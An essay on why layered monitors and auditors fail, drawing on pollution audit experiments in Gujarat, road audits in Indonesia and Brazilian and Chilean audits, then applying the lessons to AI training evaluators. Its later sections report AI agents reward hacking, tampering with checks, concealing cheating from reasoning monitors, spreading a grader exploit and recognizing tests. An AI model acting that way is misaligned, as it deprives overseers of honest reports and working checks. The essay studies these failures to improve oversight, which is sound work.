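The West Virginia team found Volkswagen's fault by using a different measurement. They had no inside knowledge of the company and didn't suspect it, but once they measured exhaust on the road, the fault was too big to miss. An accountant who learns about a false invoice in her ordinary work has direct knowledge and doesn't need a clever test. The auditors who replaced Andersen had a strong reason to look, though they mostly used the same methods as other auditors and had to learn about the companies from scratch.

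One of these advantages can be useless without the others. Boeing's authorized representatives had direct knowledge, but they depended on Boeing for their jobs. Short sellers can profit from exposing a fraud, but they usually have to piece it together from public documents. The West Virginia team needed regulators who could threaten to keep Volkswagen's cars off the market. Officials who miss a fault may still be essential for acting on it once somebody else has found it.

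This suggests some cheap improvements for a principal. Ann could tell every waiter and cook how to reach her without going through Bob, and promise a reward for information that proves correct. She could also let a supplier or a regular customer see the steak figures. None of these people would be a new layer above Bob, and most of them would never report anything. But the cook, unlike Bob and Carol, knows how many steaks he grilled.

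### Blind spots that nobody has seen

One objection to learning from these cases is that we know only about the blind spots that somebody eventually noticed. The ICCT (2020) lists undiscovered cheating software among the unknowns about emissions from American vehicles.

The Andersen study partly answers the question, because it estimates how many frauds stay hidden without finding each one. But it can count only the kinds of fraud that close scrutiny reveals. Suppose 12 per cent of companies are cheating, and a quarter of them do it in a way that no auditor, journalist or short seller can detect. Normal scrutiny exposes 3 per cent of companies and intense scrutiny exposes 9 per cent. The method then gives a detection rate of one third, when the true rate is one quarter. Neither level of scrutiny exposes the undetectable frauds, so comparing the two levels cannot reveal them.

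The cases are also biased in the opposite direction. When the EPA's laboratory catches a dirty engine, the carmaker fixes it and hardly anyone hears about it. Outside investigations that find nothing also mostly go unnoticed, while official failures become famous. The Volkswagen case therefore proves that the laboratory test had a blind spot, but a government can't use it to decide whether its next $69,000 would do more good with a university or with another inspector.

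A principal can learn more by trying a new kind of check on randomly chosen cases, including ones nobody suspects. If a regulator tested 100 randomly chosen car models on the road and found no large gaps, it could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of all models had one. It would still know nothing about faults that do not show up on the road.

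## When has checking the auditors worked?

A regulator can find out what its official monitors are missing by arranging a second measurement itself. The pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat did this in an experiment in 2009 and 2010.

### The auditors of Gujarat

Factories in Gujarat that could pollute heavily had to submit an environmental audit every year. The state's High Court imposed this rule in 1996, after farmers sued the government over factory waste in an irrigation canal. Each plant chose and paid an audit firm, which visited three times a year, sampled the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported the results to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

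Under the court's safeguards, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But hardly anyone checked the reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) asked the regulator, the auditors and the factories for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, and all three agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average. Most were textile plants, where a proper audit cost around $800, so many auditors cannot have taken all the samples.

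The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit these audits. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool. This was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
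- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. They made these back-checks without warning, usually within two weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 an audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

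Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants in the old system. This let the researchers compare the auditors' readings with independent ones under both systems. The table shows the percentage of readings within the legal limit, as implied by the published estimates.

| System | According to the auditors | According to the back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
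| The plant chooses and pays the auditor | 85 | 56 | 29 |
| The new system | 67 | 62 | 5 |

Under the old system, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a plant obeying the law. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80 per cent.

The old reports also suggest how the auditors produced them. For particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gases, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with only 19 per cent of the back-checks. Many back-checks were far above that range, as one would expect if auditors were covering up for their clients, but others were far below it. An auditor who had measured a very clean plant would have had no reason to make it look dirtier. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than taking a proper sample. These auditors therefore had two of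 Bob's possible failings, since they had not looked and they reported what suited the client.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firms reported more pollution under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest firms.

Duflo and colleagues compare back-checks to Rahman's planted tests. The back-checks in Gujarat needed no planted pollution, because pollution varies on its own and an auditor who has not measured it cannot be sure what the college will find when it back-checks.

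### Cleaner water

Factories in the new system also responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that ran the study, gives the reduction as 28 per cent.

Nearly all of this fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The cleanest three quarters of readings hardly changed, and the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only about three percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues think the regulator's penalties explain this pattern. When a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. When a plant exceeded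 ten times the limit, the regulator did so in over 70 per cent of cases. A plant slightly above the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report.

The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting. Part of the fall reflects extremely high readings at a few plants under the old system, and limiting the influence of the top 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11. The researchers argue that the extreme readings are genuine, because the same plants had broken the rules before. The colleges that did the back-checks also made most of the final measurements. These colleges were the top layer of auditing in the experiment, and Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors.

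The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. Gujarat's existing system was so bad that reform could achieve a lot, so a country with better auditors would probably gain less.

### Four changes at once

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. There were too few plants to test each change separately, and some would probably have failed alone. If the board had only raised the fee, auditors could have pocketed the extra money or passed it back to their clients. With back-checks alone, auditors would still have competed for contracts, and a reputation for leniency would have helped them win. With random assignment but no minimum fee, an honest auditor might have lost money on every visit.

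When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, while reports under the old system did not jump. The timing suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, though something else might have changed at the same moment.

But the bonus cannot have been the auditors' only reason to do the work. The researchers estimated that travelling to a plant and taking proper samples cost about $520, while the difference between the best and the worst pay was only $350, so an auditor who cared only about that year's income would have skipped the visit. The auditors had also reported more honestly in the first year, when Duflo and colleagues had announced no penalty for inaccuracy. Perhaps they feared losing their certificates or their place in a well-paid scheme, or did the job once they were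 paid enough to do it.

Auditors also became more accurate at plants in the old system when their work there had just been back-checked in a surprise visit. Duflo and colleagues treat this as tentative evidence that the risk of a back-check matters even without a bonus.

### What the state kept

The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012 but also needed the High Court's permission, which came in 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors to plants at random and the plants have paid a fixed fee. But 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reported in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the board had still not introduced on-site back-checks. Its officials read through the audit reports instead. A former official said the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suspects the cause was a shortage of money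 or staff, or the influence of the existing auditors.

The state kept the changes that stop a plant from choosing a lenient auditor, but left out back-checks, which reveal whether the auditor has measured anything. Without back-checks, an auditor on a fixed fee earns the same whether or not they take the measurements, like Bob on a flat wage.

India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later examined 26 of the audit reports from 2017 to 2019. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, states that the audits' figures did not match those from the board's inspections or from automatic monitors at the plants. It concludes that the purpose of the audits "is defeated".

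This does not prove that auditors had gone back to making up numbers. The sample was small, it included power stations and refineries unlike the textile plants in the experiment, and readings taken on different days will differ anyway. CAG's main complaints were about other things, such as missing figures for total emissions and the public's lack of access to the reports. A new round of back-checks would give a better answer, but it may not come soon, since the state abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts in 2018.

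Other states showed interest in the reforms, but the two that 3ie followed up, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, changed nothing. The national government has since adopted part of the idea. New rules from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require random assignment of environmental auditors throughout India and leave their fees to later guidelines. The rules also create an agency to manage the scheme. Its listed duties include monitoring the auditors' performance but not repeating any measurements. If an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's counts as final, which settles the dispute without showing which report was right. In March 2026, the ministry gave the National Productivity Council the job of running the scheme, according to the Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*.

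### Twice as many inspections

Around the same time, the researchers tried the simpler idea of having the board's own inspectors visit more often. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes the design. Of 960 heavily polluting plants, 481 received extra inspections. Each was guaranteed a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 per cent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. The researchers required the board to spread the extra visits randomly across these plants instead of choosing which to visit.

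Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that the number of inspections more than doubled, as did a plant's chance of being cited for breaking the rules. This extra activity did not make the board more likely to find extreme polluters, those with emissions at least five times the limit, and plants obeyed the limits only slightly more often.

They blame poor targeting. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it sent inspectors mostly to those it suspected. Half of the plants got less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The extra random visits went mostly to ordinary plants, where inspectors found small violations that the board rarely punished severely.

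Suppose ten plants in a hundred are extreme polluters. If the board makes 100 extra visits at random, about ten of them will be to extreme polluters. If it can guess well enough which plants these are to send 30 of the visits to them, it will inspect them three times as often. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections the board chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. This figure comes from a model fitted to the experiment, since they did not test a system with only random visits.

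Randomness helped in the first experiment because factories under the old audit system chose their own auditors and could pick lenient ones. It was a handicap in the inspection experiment because the regulator had been choosing sensibly where to send extra visits, and random assignment took that choice away. Other regulators may choose less well, since an inspector who decides whom to visit can also spare his friends. A regulator that always follows its suspicions may also become predictable, like the American inspectors whose choices KPMG tried to forecast, so some random checks are worth making even if they deter less.

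The two studies also support each other on the value of better information. The board targeted its visits well despite having poor information about pollution, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Honest audits would give inspectors a better idea of where to go.

### Digging up roads in Indonesia

More frequent checks worked better in Indonesia, where the economist Benjamin Olken studied 608 villages that were building roads with public money. Government auditors normally examined about 4 per cent of such projects. In 283 of the villages, chosen at random, Olken had them audit every project and let the villagers know in advance.

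J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* describes a study that measured theft by comparing what each village said it had spent with what its road should have cost. Teams of engineers dug core samples from the finished roads to estimate how much material had gone into them, and collected local prices and wages. They also built test roads to measure how much sand and gravel is normally lost during construction, so that these losses would not be counted as theft.

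Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, found that guaranteed audits reduced the missing share of spending by eight percentage points, from about 28 per cent. The savings more than covered the cost of the audits, but most of the theft continued even though everybody knew the auditors were coming. As in Gujarat, uncertain punishment is probably one reason the effect was limited. The auditors mostly found faults in procedure, such as missing receipts, which seldom led to serious penalties.

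The audits also changed how officials rewarded themselves. In villages that expected an audit, relatives of the people running the project were more likely to get jobs on it. If a village head hires his nephew at the normal wage for a normal day's work, no money is missing, so the core samples would not reveal the favour. Olken learned of it only because he had also asked who had worked on the roads. The village still gained overall, since the nephew's work went into the road, unlike stolen gravel, but the eight-point saving slightly overstates how much cleaner the projects became.

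Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring themselves. In about two thirds of the villages, organizers sent out invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in half of these villages they also handed out comment cards. On average, this had little effect on the total amount missing. It reduced missing wages but made no difference to missing materials, and materials made up three quarters of the cost. At that share, cutting missing wages by ten percentage points would reduce the total loss by only 2.5 percentage points.

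The difference makes sense because a labourer who receives half the wage in the official accounts has lost his own money, and he can tell as soon as he hears the figure. But if the gravel is five centimetres thinner than it should be, everybody in the village loses a little and hardly anybody can see it. Each villager would rather let somebody else complain, just as voters leave it to others to investigate the police. Letting people monitor is not enough if they can't see the fault or the effort isn't worth it to them.

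### A lottery in Brazil and auctions in Chile

Brazil has used random audits on a much larger scale. In 2003 its federal government began drawing municipalities in a public lottery and sending auditors to examine how they had spent federal money. Some municipalities were drawn more than once. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), the economists Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan estimate the lasting effect of an audit by comparing these municipalities with ones being audited for the first time. Because the lottery chose both groups, they should otherwise have been alike.

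Auditors found 8 per cent less corruption in places that had been audited before. An audit also made later legal action, such as a prosecution, about 20 per cent more likely. Avis and colleagues conclude from a model of politicians' behaviour that most of the reduction came from greater fear of the courts and similar consequences, and less of it from voters.

An effect of 8 per cent is modest, but it was measured after the auditors had left and excludes any improvement in towns that merely feared being drawn in the lottery. The evidence is weaker than Olken's in one way, because the count of corruption comes from the audits themselves. A mayor who has been through one audit may have learned to hide corruption from the next, in which case auditors would find less of it even if the amount hadn't fallen. Core samples from the municipality's roads would help to distinguish a real reduction from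 better concealment. The prosecutions at least make genuine deterrence plausible.

In *Distortion by Audit* (2024), María Paula Gerardino, Stephan Litschig and Dina Pomeranz found that audits of public purchasing in Chile led officials to hold fewer auctions and buy more from suppliers they had picked directly. This was a change for the worse, because auctions are normally more open and competitive, and a government worried about corruption would want its officials to use them. The national comptroller used a scoring rule to help decide which public bodies to audit, so the researchers could compare bodies just above a cut-off with similar ones just below it.

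The officials were responding to the auditors' checklist. An auction involves published rules, deadlines and scores for each bid, all of which auditors can check. A direct purchase leaves much less to check. Gerardino and colleagues found that auditors made more than twice as many checks on an auction as on a direct purchase of similar size, and therefore detected more faults in auctions.

This matters even to an honest official. Suppose each item on the checklist has a 2 per cent chance of revealing a slip. With the auction's 20 items, the chance of revealing at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent, and with nine items it is about 17 per cent. By avoiding the auction, the official halves that risk without improving anything. He may have learned this from an earlier audit that treated him fairly.

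These auditors did their job by checking what the checklist told them to check. Paying them more, or adding more back-checks of the same kind, would only have made auctions riskier. A better checklist might have auditors first find out why an official avoided an auction, then compare the prices he paid with what other public bodies paid for the same goods. Those checks would be closer to what the public wants from a purchase.

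### Outcomes that nobody can measure again

In both Gujarat and Indonesia, investigators directly measured the outcome of interest, such as the water leaving a factory or the gravel in a road. The auditors in Gujarat knew about the back-checks, which gave them a reason to work. In Indonesia, the engineers worked for Olken, and their samples showed whether the government's audits were having any effect. Without an independent measurement, it is easy to mistake activity for success, as the doubled citations in the inspection experiment show.

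A second measurement is not enough if nobody acts on it. Factories cleaned up where the board was likely to punish them, and mayors seem to have responded to the threat of prosecution. The source of the monitor's income also matters. In every market for third-party audits that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly, and AI developers often choose their outside evaluators too.

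The back-checks in Gujarat also shared the auditors' blind spots. If a factory had emptied a tank into the river at night, both the auditors and the colleges would probably have missed it. Olken's core samples avoided part of this problem because they did not depend on the paperwork that officials prepared for the auditors.

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. Some differences only require adjusting the method. For example, financial auditors need time to learn a company's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that they could keep a randomly assigned client for longer than a year. The method is much harder to extend to outcomes that no instrument can measure.

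The bonus in Gujarat rewarded auditors for agreeing with the back-checker. This works for waste water because the easiest way to predict the back-checker's reading is to take a careful reading. Suppose Ann hires a food critic to judge whether her new menu is good, and pays him a bonus if a second critic agrees. He could taste the food carefully, or he could find out that the second critic loves truffles and dislikes anything fried. If going by the second critic's tastes is the better way to predict his verdict, the bonus will reward the first critic for doing that, just as Bob gained by predicting Dan, and Ann will learn little about her menu.

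Many outcomes are harder to measure than waste water but easier than taste, because somebody can measure them eventually or at great expense. A bank cannot tell today whether a loan is sound, but in five years it will know whether the borrower has repaid, and could hold back part of the loan officer's bonus until then. A hospital cannot afford to have five specialists study every X-ray, but it could do so for one in 50 and use the results to check the doctors who read the rest. The colleges in Gujarat likewise repeated only a fifth of the readings. So the Gujarat method can probably work wherever some cases can be measured reliably, provided that the monitor can't tell in advance which cases those will be.

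Only part of the method applies to outcomes that nobody can ever measure, such as whether a judge's sentence was just. A court can still assign judges at random and make sure that neither side pays them. This removes a reason to favour one side, but it doesn't show whether an impartial judge got the sentence right.

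## What does an AI learn from several layers of evaluators?

Some of what an AI developer wants from a model is easy to measure. The developer can check whether a program gives the right output, much as the engineering colleges checked Gujarat's waste water. The quality of advice, like the quality of Ann's menu, is harder to measure. In both cases the model learns from verdicts, which usually come from several evaluators, some of whom check the others.

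### The training stack

Take a company that is training a language model to answer questions about tax. Its evaluators might form five layers:

1. Raters compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A rater who isn't a tax lawyer may well prefer a clear, confident answer that cites a rule the model has made up.
2. The company fits a reward model to these choices. If it scores one answer *d* points above another, the chance that a rater prefers it should be 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵈ), so equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of two points means 88 per cent. The company then trains the tax model to give high-scoring answers.
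3. An AI judge grades the answers on criteria such as whether every cited rule exists. Its grades also feed into the reward.
4. Staff check a sample of the judge's grades. When they disagree with it, they rewrite its criteria or retrain it.
5. Before release, the company tries the model on *held-out tests*, questions with known answers that played no part in training.

This setup varies considerably between companies, and for programming tasks an automatic test often replaces the raters and the reward model. Raters influence the AI mainly through the reward model, which statistically imitates their choices, while staff influence it by changing the judge. The held-out tests should not influence it at all.

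### The regress argument

In training, the regress of monitors becomes an argument about what the model learns:

1. Training makes a model more likely to do whatever its evaluators approve.
2. Where approval and the intended outcome differ, approval is what earns the reward.
3. A higher evaluator that corrects the difference changes what wins approval, and so becomes the new source of it.
4. The model can therefore learn to satisfy the higher evaluator, errors included, and the same applies to any evaluator placed above that one.

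A simple training method shows how this could happen. The company samples many answers, trains the model to imitate the ones its evaluators approve, and repeats. Suppose the evaluators approve every answer to a hard tax question that cites an invented rule, but only half of the honest answers, because those often sound uncertain. Each round then doubles the odds that an answer cites an invented rule. If one answer in 100 does so at the start, more than half do after seven rounds.

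Now the company adds a judge that looks up the rules and rejects four in five of the answers that cite invented ones. These answers now win approval less often than honest ones, so they die out. But suppose one answer in 10,000 cites a real rule that doesn't apply to the case, and the judge always accepts it. The odds of this fault double every round too, and after 14 rounds it appears in more than half of the answers, seven rounds later than invented rules would have without the judge.

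For the bad answer to become more common in this example, the model has to produce it at least once, since this method can only reinforce something the model has tried, and evaluators have to approve it more often than honest work. If they approved every honest answer, invented rules would have no advantage and would stay at one in 100. A company can therefore reduce the advantage of cheating by getting better at recognizing good work, as well as by catching more bad work.

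### When scores rise and results don't

In a well-known 2022 experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed that approval and outcome can diverge. They used a large reward model in place of human evaluators, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then trained a language model to score well on the smaller ones. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the score from the large model rose at first and then fell. But the large model was itself an evaluator, so the experiment measured the gap between two layers of evaluators rather than between an evaluator and the truth.

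Newer experiments use tasks with a right answer. *Countdown-Code* gives models a mathematical puzzle and lets them tamper with the program that checks their answers, so researchers can distinguish correct answers from ones that merely pass the check. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* examines thousands of attempts by agents to make programs run better. It compares an easily computed score that the agents can see with their results on held-out tasks, because an agent can raise the score without improving those results, or even while making them worse.

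Researchers can do this because they have a second way to measure the outcome. For tax advice, the company might have to wait years for an audit by the tax office.

### When the monitor joins the reward

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and another model can read it for signs of cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a 2025 test of this method by Baker and colleagues on programming tasks. The monitor could detect cheating from the written reasoning. But when the researchers made its verdicts part of the reward, extensive training led the models to keep cheating and write reasoning that concealed it. The monitor had become a new source of approval, as expected from the regress argument.

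One response is to keep some evaluators out of training, since a model can't learn from a verdict that never changes it. Using the held-out evaluators' verdicts only to choose which version to release still gives the model very little to learn from. Picking the best of 16 versions on a held-out test adds at most as much information as four yes-or-no answers, while training may use millions of verdicts. This protection weakens if staff change the training data after every bad result and reuse the same test, because the test gradually becomes another layer of training.

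A monitor can also lose its value even when its judgments are not part of the reward. Vaid cites a 2026 experiment in which Mitrani Hadida and colleagues penalized models only for their final actions, not for their written reasoning. The models learned to conceal their cheating in the reasoning too, even on tasks they had not seen in training. Agents may even respond to an evaluator that doesn't exist. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts an incident at OpenAI in which agents looked into altering their own transcripts because they wrongly believed a scorer would read them.

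Keeping evaluators out of training is still worthwhile, since it removes the most direct pressure on them. But a company can't assume they will stay as accurate as they were when it built them.

### Shaped, not merely paid

Economists usually take a worker's aims as given and change only the incentives. If a shop owner stops paying a cashier for accuracy, the cashier may stop counting the till. A finished AI model keeps behaving as its training shaped it, though nobody pays it for each answer. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that the vocabulary of principals and agents carries over to AI, but not the assumption that the agent has its own interests, which incentives must align with the principal's. They would rather ask whether the model has inherited or developed dispositions that depart from what the principal wants.

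This difference can help the principal. A model that has really learned to give honest answers might give them when no monitor is looking, just as a conscientious bookkeeper on a flat wage keeps accurate books. But a model that has learned to cheat on one task may also cheat on others.

What it takes elsewhere does not depend on the rewards alone. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) discusses research by the AI company Anthropic on models that learned to cheat in training and then misbehaved in other ways. Adding a single line to the training instructions, saying that this kind of cheating was acceptable, prevented the wider misbehaviour. The researchers' explanation is that the model had already learned, from the text it first trained on, to associate cheating with worse conduct, and the line broke the association. The evaluators approved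 the same things with or without the line, but the model drew a different lesson. This makes the step from "approval pays" to "the model aims at approval" much less secure. (It is also a slightly alarming result, as a developer might not know which lines matter.)

Good conduct may also be simpler to learn than the evaluators' mistakes. A model needs only one rule to always give the right answer, but to match an evaluator's mistakes as well, it must also learn where the evaluator is wrong. If the evaluator errs at random, there is no pattern to learn.

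*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. The researchers trained larger models on labels produced by small ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The small models, specially trained for each task, averaged 79.2 per cent accuracy. The larger models started at 75.1 per cent and reached 82.5 per cent after training on the small models' labels. To see whether the larger models had copied the small models' mistakes, the researchers looked at questions that the small model got wrong but the larger one could answer after training on correct labels. The larger models trained on the small models' labels still got 72 per cent of these questions right.

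So a student can surpass its teacher, and training can still produce the intended outcome despite a good deal of error in the layers above. But that experiment included no search for answers that the teacher would wrongly approve. Training by trial and reward does search for them, and it finds the faults that a judge accepts every time. It seems likely that scattered errors mostly cancel out and that the AI learns the consistent ones.

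### Judges that make the same mistakes

An AI judge can be the same model as the one it judges, a closer match than an auditor and an accountant who went to the same school. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, note that AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers use internally, and that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. Two copies of a model can let the same fault through without colluding.

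Researchers can measure how far two models share errors. Suppose each is right on 90 per cent of questions. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. Suppose the actual figure is 91 per cent. A standard measure, *error consistency*, is

*k* = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected)

which here is 0.09/0.18, or one half. Both models are then wrong on 5.5 per cent of questions instead of the 1 per cent expected by chance, so the second model misses more than half of the first one's mistakes. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to take account of whether the models give the same wrong answer and how confident they are.

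Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to hard exam questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84. Some of this was justified, because accurate models resemble good judges. After they allowed for accuracy, the correlation for each judge was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a larger Llama model as 67 per cent. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

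A company might respond by using a competitor's model as the judge. But when Goel and colleagues compared 130 models, they found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They caution that their results are correlations and rest on multiple-choice questions. The models are also old by now, so someone should repeat the measurement on current ones. If the trend has continued, switching to another developer's judge adds less independence each year.

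Judges can also fail when they are given the correct answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade three other models' security analyses of computer code. The jurors saw the code, the analysis, the reasoning behind it and the correct answer. Human reviewers had marked 34 of the analyses as incorrect, and the jury agreed on only four of them. In one case all three jurors accepted a technically impossible explanation of a security flaw. When the researchers told the jury to demand quoted evidence for each claim, it accepted almost nothing.

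On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the jury agreed with the first reviewers at about 0.15. A human expert with the same material reached 0.56, so better agreement was possible. All three jurors came from one company, so their three votes may have provided little more information than one. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, call the AI judge a "second-order agency problem" for a similar reason. If commercial models all learn from much the same text, the judge may miss the most common faults.

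### A chain of weaker overseers

Some developers hope to use a chain of models to supervise an AI more capable than any person. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would oversee a stronger one still. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often this would work. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it: a party game about finding a secret killer, a debate before a judge, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a simulated escape from an AI company. They used the results to rate the models the way chess players are rated, so a 400-point lead means winning 10 of every 11 games.

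The best number of steps depends on how much the game favours the overseer. Suppose it is worth an extra 300 points to the overseer, and the model at the end of the chain is 400 points stronger than the one at the start. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is then:

| Steps | Chance at each step, per cent | Chance that all succeed, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 64 | 41 |
| 3 | 72 | 38 |
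| 4 | 76 | 33 |

Smaller steps are easier, but there are more of them, and the overseer has to succeed at every one because a single failure puts an untrustworthy model in charge of the next step. In Ann's case, by contrast, when several people count the till, only one of them has to succeed to reveal a theft.

Engels and colleagues estimate that, with a gap of 400 points and the best number of steps for each game, the chain would succeed 9.4 per cent of the time in the simulated escape, 10.0 per cent in the search for hidden flaws, 13.5 per cent in the party game and 51.7 per cent in the debate. The debate figure is only slightly better than chance, since a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

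The researchers calculated these figures from single games, in which they had told the models to deceive, without running the full chains. They assumed that the steps were independent and that a model an overseer had successfully checked could be trusted at the next step. But that model might have passed because the overseer had a blind spot, and it could then approve a successor with the same fault. The percentages are therefore a poor forecast for any real system, though the case for a few well-chosen steps over many doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

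### How one accepted cheat spreads

A verdict can change what agents do even without training. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. In some conditions, the agents could read a record of their teammates' work, with a label showing whether the automatic check had accepted it.

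The table gives results from several of his 17 experiments, all with the same OpenAI model.

| What the agent saw | Per cent who cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7 |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4 |
| A teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted | 94 |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68 |
| A cheat after review by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34 |

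Agents seem to treat an "accepted" label partly as permission. They copied identical code much more often when the record marked it as accepted. Even with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading one sentence that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. But the record also contained a way to pass a test that honest work could not pass, which would explain why many agents copied cheats the reviewer had rejected.

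A correction therefore works better before a cheat has been accepted. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20 per cent cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, but 82 per cent cheated if it was already labelled "accepted". Vaid recommends running hidden tests before accepting any work. He also suggests studying whether removing rejected cheats from the record helps, but he did not test this.

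In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for agents without one.

The habit did not always carry over to a second problem. Within the same conversation, agents who had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on the second problem than those who had not (70 per cent against 32 per cent). But the figure was 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and none of the 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated on the second problem. The model's weights never changed, so these experiments do not show what would happen if a company trained a model on the accepted work.

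One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid thinks differences in training may partly explain this, but he mentions another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than its OpenAI rival. His tasks were all of one kind, and he planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

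Something similar happened with less prompting in a September 2026 study of AI agents working on proofs, according to the news site tbreak. After the agents had solved 37 problems honestly, one found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick for exploiting it spread through a shared library and helped clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents objected but had no way to stop it. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, is more cautious about concluding that cheating spread between agents in incidents outside the laboratory, because agents that found others' tips may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

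### Ten thousand planted tests

AI evaluators are much easier to test than human ones, because a developer can give them thousands of planted tests at little cost. If Bob reports the shortage on all 20 nights when Ann has taken money, she can be 95 per cent confident only that he misses fewer than about 14 per cent of shortages. A judge that catches all of 10,000 planted faults probably misses fewer than 0.03 per cent of faults like them. Unlike an employer with a human inspector, the developer can also clear the judge's memory after each case, so that it can't learn which cases are tests, and can repeat a case with one detail changed, as Vaid did with his labels.

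Establishing the right answers takes the most work. Li and colleagues needed human reviewers to assess fewer than 60 analyses from each model. Planted faults are also limited to the kinds that somebody has thought of.

The model may also recognize the test. Suppose it misbehaves in 2 per cent of real jobs but never when it knows it is being tested, and it recognizes nine tests out of ten. It will then misbehave in only 0.2 per cent of tests. As with Volkswagen's cars, running more of the same tests would not correct the error.

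*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports cases in which Claude Opus 4.6, examined before its release, believed it was being tested but did not say so. Someone reading only its answers would not have known. Recognizing a test isn't misconduct, and a model may behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. To find out, researchers can weaken the model's sense of being tested by directly altering its internal activity, a technique called *steering*, and see whether its behaviour changes. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), simple steering worked better than more complicated methods when Anthropic tried this on a Claude Sonnet model.

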